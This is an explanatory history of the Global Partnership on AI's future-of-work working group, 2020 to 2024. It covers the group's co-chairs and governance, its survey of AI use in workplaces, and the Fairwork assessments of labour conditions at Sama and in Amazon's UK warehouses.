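# The leadership of the Global Partnership on AI's working group on the future of work, 2020 to 2024

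## What the working group was, who led it and who supported it

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an initiative in which governments and independent experts work together on the responsible use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, agreed to host its secretariat. The OECD (2020) announced at the launch that GPAI's purpose was to bridge the gap between theory and practice in AI policy, with experts from industry, government, civil society and universities carrying out research and pilot projects.

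One of GPAI's four expert working groups dealt with the future of work. From 2020 to 2024 it studied what happens to workers and workplaces when organisations adopt AI. Six people led it over those years, usually two at a time.

### How GPAI was organised

Canada and France had spent two years preparing the partnership, which FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* traces to a statement on AI that the two countries made in June 2018. A draft fact sheet from the French government, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the planned body under an earlier name, with a steering committee, working groups, a secretariat and a yearly plenary of experts. GPAI kept all of these. The model was the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, according to *Cheffe / Chef de projet du Centre d'expertise de Paris*, a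 2025 job advertisement from Inria, the French national institute for digital research. Unlike the IPCC, which reviews existing research by others, GPAI set out to run its own projects.

A Council of member governments headed GPAI. The organisation chart in GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020) shows a Steering Committee, a plenary of all the experts, and the working groups below the Council. The working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two centres of expertise supported the experts, one at Inria in Paris and the other at CEIMIA in Montreal.

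GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which the Council approved in revised form in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, gives the fullest account of each body's role. The Council met once a year at ministerial level and three times a year at working level, and it made the final decisions. The Steering Committee had six government seats and six expert seats, and turned the working groups' proposals into a yearly work plan. The secretariat supported both bodies but was not involved in the substance of the experts' work. Membership carried no legally binding obligations, so governments did not have to follow a working group's recommendations. GPAI was also meant to focus on applying the AI principles that the OECD had adopted in 2019, rather than on high-level norms.

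### The mandate

The working group began with an "illustrative mandate", a list for its members to discuss and put in order, which is reproduced in an appendix to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020). The list included critical technical analysis of how AI can empower workers and increase productivity, as well as the questions of how workers and employers can prepare for the future of work and how to preserve job quality, inclusiveness, health and safety.

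The group had two tasks due by the first plenary, collecting real uses of AI in firms and assessing AI-based methods for training workers, and seven more that could wait. It formed six sub-groups, two for the urgent tasks and four for topics from the longer list: human-machine collaboration, bias, working conditions, and a "living lab" where people could exchange experience of AI tools. It formed no separate sub-group to review whether private-sector experiments would carry over to public employment and social services.

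The wording soon changed. *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on the future of work*, a 2020 post by Harayama and Bauer on the OECD's AI website, still paired the empowerment of workers with higher productivity. The mandate printed in GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021) does not mention productivity. The group was now to analyse how AI affects workers and to ask how job quality could be "preserved or even improved". GPAI gave no reason for the change. It may have been only editorial, but it fits the group's later projects, which dealt much more with working conditions than with output.

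In 2022 the Steering Committee made education and training an explicit part of the group's mandate, covering both the preparation people need for future jobs and the use of AI in providing it. Michela Milano of the University of Bologna had led a sub-group on training from the first year. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2022) describes the two proposals for 2023 that the group made in response: training courses for healthcare built around explainable AI (techniques that help people understand how a system reaches a decision), and a design framework for companies that build AI systems.

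### The co-chairs

| Years as co-chair | Name | Country | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Yuko Harayama | Japan | Executive director for international affairs at RIKEN, a national research institute |
| 2020–2021 | Wilhelm Bauer | Germany | Executive director of the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering (IAO) |
| 2021–2023 | Matthias Peissner | Germany | Director and head of research on human-technology interaction at Fraunhofer IAO |
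| 2022–2023 | Uday B. Desai | India | Emeritus professor and former director of the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad |
| 2023 (acting), 2024 | Lucía Velasco | Spain | Policy fellow at the European University Institute (in 2022) |
| 2024 | Alexandre Shee | Not given in the group's list | Vice president of corporate development and strategy at Sama (in 2023) |

There is no record of how Harayama and Bauer came to lead the group. Their post and the 2020 report describe them as co-chairs and don't mention a vote. The end of Harayama's term is clearer, because in September 2023 she signed the foreword to a Japanese student team's report, published by GPAI (2023), as co-chair for 2020–2021.

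Peissner helped Bauer, his colleague at Fraunhofer, coordinate the group from its start in 2020, and in 2021 he signed its yearly report as a third co-chair. Bauer is not on the 2022 list of experts, and Peissner signed that year's report with Desai. Their German institute supplied a co-chair for four years in a row.

The next leaders also came from within the group. Desai had run the living lab sub-group since 2020. Velasco was a member by 2021, when she was chief of staff to Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. She became acting co-chair in 2023 after Desai left. The OECD's archive page, *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work*, lists her and Shee as the co-chairs for 2024, with Harayama and Peissner among the ordinary members. Shee worked at Sama, a company whose workers label training data for AI developers, according to insideHPC's *Report Highlights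 Policy Changes to Manage AI Displacement* (2023).

### What a co-chair could decide

Under the 2022 terms, a co-chair first had to be a GPAI expert. Each member government could nominate up to three people, and specialists could also nominate themselves with a CV and a statement of interest. The Steering Committee recommended candidates, and the Executive Council, which was the Council in its working-level format, appointed them to unpaid, renewable three-year terms. The Steering Committee then assigned experts to working groups, taking their interests into account. GPAI could have at most six experts per member, or 150 in total with the 25 members counted in its *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022.

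Any expert in a working group could stand for co-chair. The group elected co-chairs by simple majority for one-year terms and could re-elect the same person twice. After that, the person could serve again only if nobody else in the group was willing or able to. Peissner's three years match this limit if 2021 counts as his first term.

The co-chairs had few powers. They called the group's meetings and decided how confidential each one was. They helped edit the annual report that combined the results of all four working groups. They could attend Steering Committee meetings as observers, and comment if invited, but only when the committee met in an extended format in which it took no decisions.

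The working group's leaders could not start a project on their own. The working group proposed projects, the Steering Committee assembled them into a work plan, and the Executive Council approved the plan. The leaders could not decide alone to publish a result either, because every project had at least three leads, all of whom had to approve what it produced. The group's internal decisions also needed a two-thirds majority.

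As a result, co-chairs worked mostly by persuasion. The project leaders were closest to the content. They included Yann Ferguson, a French sociologist who ran the survey of AI in workplaces, and Mark Graham of the Oxford Internet Institute, who ran the project on fair work. Desai was both a co-chair and a project leader, since he continued to lead the living lab.

These rules date from late 2022, and the first co-chairs may have worked under somewhat different ones. Earlier practice seems to have been similar, though. According to GPAI's 2021 report, the experts "collectively decided" on that year's two projects, following guidance from the Steering Committee.

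The terms also required experts to declare that they had no conflict of interest and to withdraw from any decision in which they had a stake. This rule clearly applied in December 2023, when the fair work project published a rating of working conditions at Sama. Shee was a vice president there at the time and, as of the month before, a member of the working group. The summary on the *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* page credits the work to GPAI experts and the Oxford Internet Institute, and does not mention any role for Shee or any withdrawal.

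### The experts

Harayama and Bauer started with 27 experts from 15 countries. By November 2021 there were 34, of whom 25 came from science, seven from industry, one from government and one from a trade union. About 40 per cent were women. Every GPAI member had nominated one or two of the experts.

One trade unionist was little union representation for a body concerned with workers, and the balance improved a little in 2022. According to GPAI's report for that year, the group had 36 experts, about 42 per cent of them women. Two thirds (24) still came from science, with five from industry, three from trade unions, two from international organisations, and one each from government and civil society. The report's list of names, however, includes four people from union organisations, in Germany, France, Sweden and Denmark. Eight further specialists helped with the projects.

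The archive page for 2024 lists a smaller group of 25, including the co-chairs, plus seven external experts, who by then included Ferguson and Graham. Stijn Broecke, an OECD economist, was an observer throughout, which was meant to keep the group from duplicating the OECD's research.

Experts took part as individuals, even those nominated by a government, and represented neither their country nor their employer. This let governments pay for and publish the group's findings without being bound by them. The group's yearly reports carry a disclaimer that the opinions are those of the experts. The 2020 disclaimer mistakenly attributes the future of work report to the working group on responsible AI, apparently because someone copied it from another group's paper.

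### The Paris centre

Under the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the centres were to provide administrative and research support for the experts' projects and plan the yearly plenary. The Paris centre supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, and the Montreal centre supported the other two. Harayama and Bauer described the Paris centre's support as logistical, technical and scientific. They named Sarah Lamoudi as the person at the centre to whom companies could send descriptions of their AI systems. The 2020 report lists her as project leader there.

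By 2022 GPAI called such bodies Expert Support Centres, and their duties had become more detailed. They organised meetings, helped the groups work with outside organisations, signed contracts with service providers and kept the accounts for money given to projects. They also ran the elections for the chair of the whole expert body and for the experts' seats on the Steering Committee. Before a centre entered a collaboration that involved outside funds or other significant support, it had to inform the Executive Council, and any single member government could stop the plan by objecting.

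The centres received nothing from the secretariat's budget, to which the member governments contributed in equal shares. France, through Inria, was therefore probably the main funder of the Paris centre, but no figures for the centre's budget or staff have been found. In the 2025 job advertisement, Inria sought a project manager on a fixed-term contract to work under the head of the centre. The duties could include running a network of experts on AI and work, building an international network of students, and following projects from first idea to published result. The finance coordinator and the communications manager named in the advertisement belonged to Inria's wider AI programme, so the centre was probably a small team that relied on Inria for such services. By then there was also a third centre, the Japanese institute NICT in Tokyo, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national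 AI strategy*.

In the one research expense on record, GPAI paid for a postdoctoral researcher, whom Oxford University hired in September 2021 to work on the fair work project. This was probably Callum Cant, since the 2022 report credits a postdoctoral researcher of that name with writing the project's principles.

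## Harayama and Bauer, 2020 to 2021: a survey of AI in workplaces

Yuko Harayama came to the working group from science policy. She served on Japan's council for science and technology policy before joining RIKEN, and in 2020 GPAI also listed her as Japan's coordinator with the OECD. Wilhelm Bauer, who came from applied engineering, ran Fraunhofer IAO and directed the IAT, a research institute at the University of Stuttgart.

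Harayama explained her approach to students in Tokyo in November 2022, according to *GPAI SUMMIT 2022 “The Future of Work” Side Event*, an account by the event's host, the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives. She argued that finding out how AI might affect work requires observing actual workplaces. She wanted students to do the observing because they would have to live with the results. In her 2023 preface to the Japanese students' report, published by GPAI, she added that companies adopting AI would need to look beyond cost, performance, benefits and risks, and that governments would need rules based on a view of society as a whole. She made no forecast, at the event or in the preface, of how many jobs AI would destroy.

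In the group's reports from these two years, Bauer's views appear only in the foreword to GPAI's 2021 yearly report, which he signed with Harayama and Matthias Peissner. The three proposed to observe AI in the workplace first, then analyse how its effects differ by sector, gender and region, and only then try out solutions and write guidelines. They also wanted the group to become "a factory of ideas" for a better and more inclusive future of work.

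Peissner had been an ordinary member in 2020 and led no sub-group. GPAI gave no reason for adding him as a third co-chair, but since he stayed on and Bauer left, the appointment looks like a handover within Fraunhofer.

### The six sub-groups

Harayama and Bauer divided the work among sub-groups, each with its own leaders and its own planned result.

| Sub-group | Leaders | Planned result |
|---|---|---|
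| Use cases | Yann Ferguson | A catalogue of AI systems in workplaces |
| Training | Michela Milano | Reports on training people for AI and on using AI to train them |
| Human-machine collaboration | SeongWon Park, Laurence Devillers | Four scenarios for work with collaborative robots and chatbots |
| Bias | Marianne Wanamaker | A paper on discrimination by AI in personnel decisions |
| Working conditions | Mark Graham, Anne-Marie Imafidon | Benchmarks for the fair use of AI at work |
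| Living lab | Uday B. Desai | A virtual place to exchange experience of AI tools |

Ferguson's sub-group was the largest, with eleven members besides him, and the only one with substantial results by the first plenary in November 2020. The other sub-groups planned to use its catalogue. Graham and Imafidon had two members, one of them the OECD's observer, and were still discussing their method. Their topic later became the AI for Fair Work project, and Desai's became the Living Lab. In 2021 the catalogue became the Observation Platform.

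### The questionnaire

Ferguson began by sorting other researchers' predictions according to what they expected to happen to workers. AI might replace, complement, dominate or augment them, or free them for more human tasks, and it might also divide the workforce into winners and losers. Researchers who judged whole occupations predicted that more than 40 per cent of jobs would disappear, while those who looked at separate tasks predicted a loss of around 10 per cent, with about half of all occupations changing. Ferguson's sub-group asked people what had happened when one particular AI system arrived in one organisation, and did not try to settle this dispute.

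The questionnaire began with details about the respondent and the company, followed by nine parts. The first eight covered what the system was, who planned it and why, whether it used employees' personal data, how people interacted with it, which ethical questions its designers had considered, how the organisation introduced it, what effects anyone had assessed beforehand, and what had changed afterwards. The ninth was for comments. The experts grouped the answers under five headings for analysis: motives, the participation of workers, human-machine interaction, ethics, and effects on jobs and organisation.

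Answers were anonymous. Respondents who did not know an answer had to write "I don't know", since ignorance was also informative. For example, designers generally did not know whether unions or employers' associations had given any guidance on their systems.

People could fill in the form alone or answer an expert's questions. The first method brought in many responses quickly, but the data were often too poor to use, as the group admitted a year later in GPAI's *AI observatory at the workplace* (2021).

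The experts chose to collect cases that were as diverse as possible, rather than a representative sample, because they wanted to capture many kinds of actors, users and systems. They had about two months and found their cases through their own networks. A representative sample would have required some list of the workplaces that used AI, which a group of volunteers could hardly have drawn up in that time. The choice was reasonable, but it means the catalogue cannot show how common an effect is, only that it exists and how it comes about.

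### The first 53 cases

By November 2020 the sub-group had 53 use cases from eight countries. Most respondents were directors, managers or designers, and most were men.

The most common use of AI was to help people make decisions. Systems predicted calls to an insurer, prioritized citizens' requests to a city, or looked for billing errors in retirement homes. In almost all the cases, a person made the final decision. The respondents gave a practical reason rather than an ethical one. They said the systems produced probabilities from limited information about their surroundings, so somebody had to supply the context and catch the mistakes.

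Some of the reported benefits were concrete. At a public health institute, software that screened images for diabetic eye disease halved the number of images that people had to read. Zookeepers could save up to an hour a day of watching video of animals. But at a technology company that used AI to find pirated web content, any drop in the model's accuracy exposed human reviewers to more graphic material, which affected their mental health and how long they stayed in the job.

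Only one of the cases described AI as a quick way to cut jobs. In a food company's warehouse, a voice system told workers which goods to pick. The company planned the system for two years without involving its works council, the elected body that represents employees. The council then forced a three-month negotiation, which removed some functions so that the workers, not the machine, would set the pace. A quarter of the jobs were still lost. The remaining workers needed little training, lost their calculation skills and product knowledge, and had more monotonous and lonelier work.

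This respondent was probably close to the works council, since a manager would be unlikely to write of "the dumbing down of the workers". If so, the bleakest case in the catalogue is also one of the few that came from the workers' side, and similar effects may have gone unreported elsewhere. The finding that AI rarely replaces people is therefore weaker than it looks, because it rests largely on the motives that managers and designers gave. Even their accounts included indirect job losses. A dairy laboratory laid nobody off when it introduced a robot but stopped taking on temporary workers, and public administrations moved staff to new tasks and did not hire.

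Answers about ethics were the least consistent. European respondents knew the EU's data protection law, but many confused transparency with other things, and some thought the whole subject was exaggerated. Clients mostly asked whether a system worked, except for public bodies, which worried about discrimination and decisions they could not trace.

GPAI called the catalogue "very unbalanced" because it lacked ordinary users and employee representatives. The first cases were also unevenly spread across regions. In the breakdown GPAI published in 2021, 54 per cent came from Western Europe, 20 per cent from North America, 15 per cent from East Asia, 9 per cent from South-East Asia and 2 per cent from Eastern Europe. About a third came from IT and telecommunications, where people could be expected to accept AI more readily than most.

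### The student interviews of 2021

As a remedy, the group recruited five doctoral students who could interview and had some knowledge of AI at work, and gave them the title of GPAI Junior Investigator. They worked mainly in France, Italy, Spain and Canada. Each was to hold eight interviews in the respondent's own language, then transcribe and translate them. The interviews lasted about an hour and a quarter, and the students could drop questions that did not fit and pursue those that did. They delivered 30 of the 40 planned interviews.

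The interviews were meant to correct two problems with the first round, its thin answers and its lack of responses from users. They helped with the first problem, because a form would probably not have produced the detailed accounts behind the 2021 findings.

The users proved much harder to reach. The group had told the students to look for them, but most of the systems were still proofs of concept, small trials to test whether an idea is feasible. Companies had picked early adopters whom they expected to like the technology, and project managers controlled what anyone told outsiders. GPAI conceded that few end users took part. The students also added little to the geographical range, since three of their four main countries were in Western Europe.

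### Why successful trials stopped

The main finding of 2021 was that most trials met their goals, but the "vast majority" did not lead to regular use. Project leaders chose tasks that were unlikely to cause disputes, such as predicting gas consumption, detecting graffiti on trains or answering repetitive emails. Participants learned something about AI and about their own jobs. Some trials went no further because the pandemic had changed companies' plans, and a few had failed outright. In the remaining cases, the group said the organisations were not ready for the changes that regular use required.

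A tool for analysing incidents at a nuclear power plant shows how this could happen. It checked whether the plant's numerical reports were consistent with its experts' written comments, so that staff could see where the measured risk differed from the perceived risk. The company's digital team developed the tool with experts in the work itself, and it performed very well.

The technicians rarely used the tool. They already had several interfaces to manage, and it added another. The developers had concentrated on the quality of the analysis and had not asked how the tool would fit with everything else at the workstation. False alarms were another problem. Designers tend to set such tools to miss nothing, so they also flag many problems that do not exist, and somebody has to check each one. After this experience, the project manager wanted to redesign the whole workstation and was considering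 voice control.

The case is useful because the usual advice would not have prevented the outcome. The company had consulted experts in the work, and the tool was accurate, but the company had not tested it on an ordinary working day. GPAI drew the same conclusion and recommended that trials measure more than technical performance.

Other trials met different obstacles. At a textile manufacturer, a voice assistant would have let technicians record data without leaving their machines, but they valued the walk to the data-entry room as a break from the noise and a chance to talk. At an aircraft company, an application was supposed to reduce the adjustments needed to fit a door from about ten to two, so that managers could assign anyone to the task. The skilled workers helped to design it until they sensed this aim. During the test they kept using paper, and use of the tablet reached only 10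 to 20 per cent. The problem was mainly a conflict between the workers' interests and the managers', which better ergonomics would not have resolved.

The dairy laboratory put its robot into regular use only after the quality manager agreed to take responsibility for the robot's mistakes. The robot was built to work beside people, but its safety certification did not cover that, so the company kept it in a separate area behind windows.

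The group drew seven recommendations from these experiences. It called for better trials, closer work with academic researchers, interfaces that keep the user thinking, explanations suited to each job, general training in AI that does not depend on a supplier, independent ethics committees, and more diverse design teams.

The main finding is uncertain because the group published no count of how many trials succeeded or stopped, and the judgement that they had succeeded came mostly from the people who ran them. Those people's admission that the systems then went unused is more believable, because it did not make them look good. But some trials may only have been paused until the pandemic ended, and the group did not report checking later.

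### Japan and Mexico, 2022 to 2023

Harayama remained an expert after her term as co-chair and led the Japanese part of the survey with Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo. Nine students there collected 12 cases for the second round. *AI Observation Platform Report* (Ferguson, 2022) presents these cases alongside the European and Canadian interviews.

One of the Japanese cases was a system for a child protection office. Staff entered details of a case, and the system displayed an overall risk, a chart and similar past cases. The students praised it for speeding up work and reducing strain on staff. But the "overall risk" was the percentage of similar past cases in which officials had taken the child into temporary protection. It therefore measured officials' past decisions, which may not match the danger to the child. Interviewers who concentrated on the benefits for staff could easily miss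 this.

Ferguson acknowledged that most interviews in both rounds were with designers, who tended to present their work favourably, especially to an interviewer from GPAI. He advised readers to treat the results as intentions, not as achievements that users had confirmed. The first students had searched their interviews for good examples of each stage in introducing AI, but found none of a company that had properly assessed the effects on workers in advance.

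In the next, much larger Japanese survey, 45 students from three Japanese universities and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied 45 applications in 18 industries between August 2022 and January 2023. Harayama and Ema supervised the students and handled contact with GPAI. Twenty of the systems supported people's thinking and decisions, the largest category, while ten took over mental work in services. This agrees with the finding from 2020, although the students again chose their own cases.

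The team also made some progress towards hearing from users. In the previous round its students had interviewed developers in the care industry. Now they spoke to care managers about a system that proposes care plans for elderly people. The managers thought it useful, especially for newcomers and those who work without colleagues. But it had two faults that a developer has little reason to mention. Self-employed managers, who needed it most, could not afford it. The system had also learned from data that reflected places with facilities and staff nearby, so some of its suggestions made no sense in thinly populated areas.

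Masayo Fujimoto, a sociologist at Doshisha University who supervised 17 of the students, was more pessimistic about jobs than the group had been in 2020. In GPAI's report on the survey, she expected banks to need far fewer of the women who worked for them as part-time clerks. She argued that Japanese rules on layoffs would lead companies to move regular employees to other departments, while people on irregular contracts would probably lose their work. Her forecast was not a result of the survey, but it concerned workers whom interviews with managers and designers were unlikely to reach.

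In 2023 the project looked at such workers more directly, when a student team in Mexico studied gig workers, who take short jobs, often through online platforms. The OECD's web page on the group's publications, *The Future of Work Working Group*, describes this as a change of method, although the questionnaire stayed the same. The yearly report combined the Mexican study with one from Japan and one by Ferguson that drew on LaborIA, a French programme on AI at work. The OECD page lists three generations of students, from Europe and Canada, Japan, and Mexico. It does not list New Zealand, where the experts had planned a team for 2023.

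The working group paid students for the cases they collected. The payments may have helped the catalogue grow, but they gave students little reason to spend weeks looking for one reluctant user when a willing designer was easier to find.

### The size of the catalogue

GPAI never gave a consistent account of how many cases it had.

| Publication | Starting figure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI, yearly report, 2020 | None | 53 |
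| GPAI, yearly report, 2021 | 54 | 84 |
| GPAI, survey report, 2021 | 80 | 110 |
| GPAI, yearly report, 2022 | 110 | Almost 140 |
| Ferguson, survey report, 2022 | None | More than 130 |

In both reports from November 2021, the students added 30 cases, so the disagreement is about how many cases existed before. The survey report is itself inconsistent, with 54 interviews for 2020 on one page and 80 use cases on another. The higher figure may include forms that people filled in without an interview, or cases that arrived after the first report, but GPAI did not explain it. The 2022 yearly report starts from the higher figure and attributes the increase to cases from Japan, Germany and France. The 45 applications in the larger Japanese survey would be additional, since that survey was still running when the 2022 report appeared.

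The catalogue also took longer to reach other researchers than the experts had hoped. According to GPAI, they had planned to build a prototype online platform for it in 2022, but postponed this to 2023 because recruiting students took priority. GPAI's project page, *Observation platform of AI at the workplace*, lists the survey reports for 2021, 2022 and 2023, but not the catalogue.

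## Peissner and Desai, 2022 to 2023: standards for fair work and the turn to generative AI

In 2021 the co-chairs had planned to observe AI in workplaces before trying out solutions and writing guidelines. Matthias Peissner of Fraunhofer IAO and Uday B. Desai, former director of the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad, led the working group through this later stage.

In their foreword to GPAI's 2022 annual report, Peissner and Desai emphasized students, who would have to work with AI for the rest of their careers. Students were already collecting cases for the Observation Platform, and a new team in India and France began building software for the Living Lab. To make better use of the group's limited time, Rina Joosten, a Dutch entrepreneur, led the experts in drawing up a strategy that could help the co-chairs and project leaders choose their priorities.

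Desai left in 2023, before the end of his term, and Lucía Velasco served as acting co-chair. It is not clear why he left.

### The case against general principles

The group launched AI for Fair Work in October 2021 because its experts thought that existing ethics principles did little for workers. The OECD, the European Parliament, Microsoft and the Vatican had all studied the ethics of AI at work. According to GPAI, the principles from such efforts were too general to enforce, and organisations could largely decide for themselves what the principles required. Workers had also had little say in the debate.

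GPAI had no power over companies, so it could not enforce more specific standards either. The project eventually chose to publish scores, in the hope that consumers, investors and business partners would act on them.

The Oxford team drafted its principles from a review of earlier research. It then interviewed 21 people in depth and held a focus group to bring different views together. The organisations consulted ranged from Uber and Microsoft to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The team then revised the draft and ran a wider survey. GPAI reported that 117 people had completed the survey, but Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* that the team had circulated it to 117 people. If they are right, the number of replies is unknown.

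The result was a list of ten principles, each with benchmarks, published in November 2022. Employers were to guarantee fair work, build fair production networks, promote explainability, strive for equity, make fair decisions, use data fairly, enhance safety, create future-proof jobs, avoid inappropriate uses of AI, and strengthen the collective voice of workers.

### From ten principles to five

In 2023 GPAI formally partnered with Fairwork, a project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center that rates working conditions at digital platforms. Together they replaced the ten principles with five, each worth two points. A company can earn the second point only if it has earned the first.

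| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the local minimum wage for all hours worked | At least a local living wage |
| Conditions | Safe working conditions | Paid leave and a safety net |
| Contracts | Clear contracts that last as long as the project | Secure employment |
| Management | Fair treatment, without bullying or discrimination | Clear systems for data, explanations and appeals |
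| Representation | Freedom to organise and be heard | A share in governing the company, or steps towards collective bargaining |

Cant and colleagues said they changed the principles to reflect what mattered most to workers in the two companies they had studied, and because they needed a list they could use for scoring. The OECD's page *The Future of Work Working Group* likewise attributes the new emphasis to the people interviewed, who kept raising these basic issues.

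Fairwork already used the same five headings to rate platforms, so the interviews were probably not the only influence. The new list made companies easier to compare, but it also moved the project away from AI. Only one of the ten points, the second under management, sets requirements for AI systems themselves. It still covers explainability and the fair use of data, but future-proof jobs and inappropriate uses of AI no longer have their own headings. An employer could therefore score nine out of ten without explaining how its AI systems work.

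The group had proposed to score at least four prominent employers that used AI heavily and to publish the results by the end of 2023. It studied two companies and scored one.

### Sama: data workers in Kenya and Uganda

Sama labels the data that AI systems learn from, such as images for self-driving cars. In 2023 it employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people at a time in East Africa, and it had a reputation as an ethical company that hired people from poor backgrounds. Sama asked for the assessment but did not fund the research and had no veto over the findings.

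The researchers spent two weeks in the region in April and May 2023, visited three of Sama's centres and conducted 46 interviews. Sama put them in touch with some employees, and they found other current and former workers through earlier interviewees, without the company's knowledge. This was a sensible precaution, since a worker remarked during one visit that the managers were not shouting as usual because the researchers were there.

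At first, Sama appeared to meet none of the five principles. Workers described unpaid overtime, and one reported weeks of 60 hours or more. Many had contracts of one or three months, sometimes for years, so a manager could get rid of anyone by not renewing. People without a contract went on "the bench", waiting unpaid in case the company called them back. One woman's daily target had risen from 500 tasks to 800 since 2019, and she had worked seven days a week for over a year. Others spoke of sexual harassment, of pregnant colleagues who lost their jobs shortly before they qualified for maternity leave, and of software that monitored their screens.

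Sama did not dispute these findings when it received them in August 2023. Its senior managers said they had been unaware of how widely the company used one-month contracts. They made or promised 24 changes, including a living wage for everyone, a system to monitor overtime, 12-month contracts by default, and a way to report a pregnancy without telling one's direct manager. They went less far on representation, arguing that Kenyan and Ugandan law limited what an employer could say about unions. By December the score had risen from zero to five.

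The score depended heavily on promises. The researchers had visited before the changes, and the report came out only four months after Sama saw the findings. They withheld points for management until another assessment could show that the company's culture had changed, but they gave a point for contracts based on a new policy.

Fairwork (2025) returned to the company and lowered the score to three.

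| Principle | Initial finding, 2023 | Published score, 2023 | Follow-up, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The researchers could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 commitments. Contracts now lasted as long as their projects, but twelve-month contracts were still not the default. Sama lost the point for a living wage because its calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. It lost the other point because workers on casual contracts did not get the same leave and health insurance as other workers.

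Part of the fall from five to three comes from stricter scoring, because this time the researchers counted a promise only if it had led to real improvements. The lower score therefore does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse. Sama had stopped using the screen-monitoring software, adopted a policy on the right to join a union, and raised its lowest salaries again. During the follow-up it made or promised another 22 changes.

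Sama had invited the researchers back but did not let them visit its sites or survey the whole workforce. They instead interviewed 32 workers, whom they found through unions, worker organisations, academic contacts and a public call. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to come forward this way. Still, the accounts of bullying, favouritism and fear of retaliation closely resemble those from 2023, when Sama had helped choose some of the interviewees.

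The 2023 report says that none of the researchers had any connection with Sama. It also thanks Alexandre Shee as the company's lead collaborator on the project, but does not discuss his place in the working group.

### Amazon: warehouses in the United Kingdom

*Fairwork Amazon Report 2024* (Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues, 2024) covers people who work under AI systems at Amazon. It draws on interviews with 22 workers, visits to two sites in Manchester, and conversations with managers and with strikers and union organisers on picket lines. The researchers called the study exploratory and did not give Amazon a score. Fairwork normally interviews 30 to 50 workers at a company, so they may have had too little evidence to give one.

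In Amazon's newer warehouses, robots carry shelves to workers who stand at fixed stations. The workers no longer walk 15 kilometres or more a day, and some said the robots had made parts of the job easier. But the pace had gone up. One worker, who had handled about 70 items an hour at a manual site, said workers at the robotic site were expected to handle at least 180. Several described the stations as lonely, and one called them "a kind of cage".

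Workers knew that Amazon measured their speed, but they did not know how it set the target. They knew that falling too far behind could bring a negative entry in the company's performance tracker, and that three such entries could lead to a formal warning. Some therefore worked as fast as they could, to be safe.

The study also suggests how targets could rise without any manager deciding to raise them. Amazon had told a parliamentary committee that targets depended partly on a site's average speed over the previous four weeks. Temporary workers who hoped for a permanent job tried to work especially fast. This pushed up the average, which fed into the targets for everyone else. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers pieced it together from interviews and Amazon's letter, and had no data on how targets had changed.

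Amazon denied that "faceless algorithms" set its targets. It said that when one site found a better way to do a task, other sites adopted it, and the higher rate followed from the improved process. It also said that its technology reduced strain, and that it had 50 per cent fewer injuries than other retail and logistics businesses in the UK. Almost everyone interviewed described persistent aches and exhaustion. The injury figure cannot be checked against these interviews. Amazon's account of its targets is consistent with them, since a better process can raise output per hour while leaving workers with more repetitive movements and less time to recover.

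The company did fairly well on pay by the project's standard. From April 2024 its lowest starting wage was 30 pence an hour above the UK's voluntary living wage, except in London, where it was 15 pence below. Workers still thought the pay was too low for the effort, and some worked up to 60 hours a week to cover their living costs.

The sharpest dispute was over unions. Amazon said it respected its employees' right to join one and pointed to its elected staff forums. The researchers replied that these forums were not independent of management. In April 2024 the GMB union took legal action against Amazon, alleging, among other things, that the company had put up codes workers could scan to cancel their union membership.

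404 Media's *Amazon’s AI Warehouses Isolate Workers and Hinder Union Organizing, New Report Finds* overstated the evidence. Workers felt more isolated beside the robots, which could well make it harder to organise. But the study did not compare union membership at robotic and manual sites, and the GMB had grown considerably at Amazon's Midlands warehouses since 2022.

The two studies included accounts from workers whom their employers had not selected, which the Observation Platform had mostly failed to gather. They also turned out to overlap, because Amazon's robotic sites rely on work much like that of Sama's employees. Cameras at these sites check whether a worker has put an item on the right shelf. When the software cannot determine this with confidence, it sends the footage to people abroad, who review it by hand.

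### The Living Lab and two smaller projects

Desai's own project grew out of the sub-group he had led since 2020. In 2022 it became a full project with two aims, to build a website where people could try out AI tools and to create a network linking existing laboratories in different countries. The website was also meant to connect the group's other work by letting visitors read cases from the Observation Platform and discuss them in light of the fair work principles.

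The students in India and France used open-source software to build a prototype, the Mini Living Lab, for GPAI's summit in Tokyo that November. GPAI described a design with case studies, chatbots, videos, training materials, national reports and a permanent video link between laboratories. Most of this would have helped people find information or each other, but apart from the chatbots, little of it would have let workers try out the kind of AI system used at work.

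The more ambitious plans for 2023 included access by phone, virtual reality, tools for redesigning jobs and, from the last quarter, online spaces for joint projects. But the group moved away from platforms that year. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) lists neither the Living Lab nor the Observation Platform among the group's projects for 2024. Desai's departure may have contributed, and the demand for quick answers about generative AI probably did too.

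The two projects on education and training were smaller. The design framework for companies, CAST (Constructive Approach to Smart Technologies), had begun outside GPAI, and its developers tested its concepts on cases from the Observation Platform. One example was a Polish maker of warehouse robots that had become a supplier of software for managing whole warehouses. The group published a report on CAST in November 2023 and planned to continue the project with the working group on innovation. The University of Bologna was to run the healthcare courses on explainable AI with a research centre in Milan, but the OECD's archive contains no report on them.

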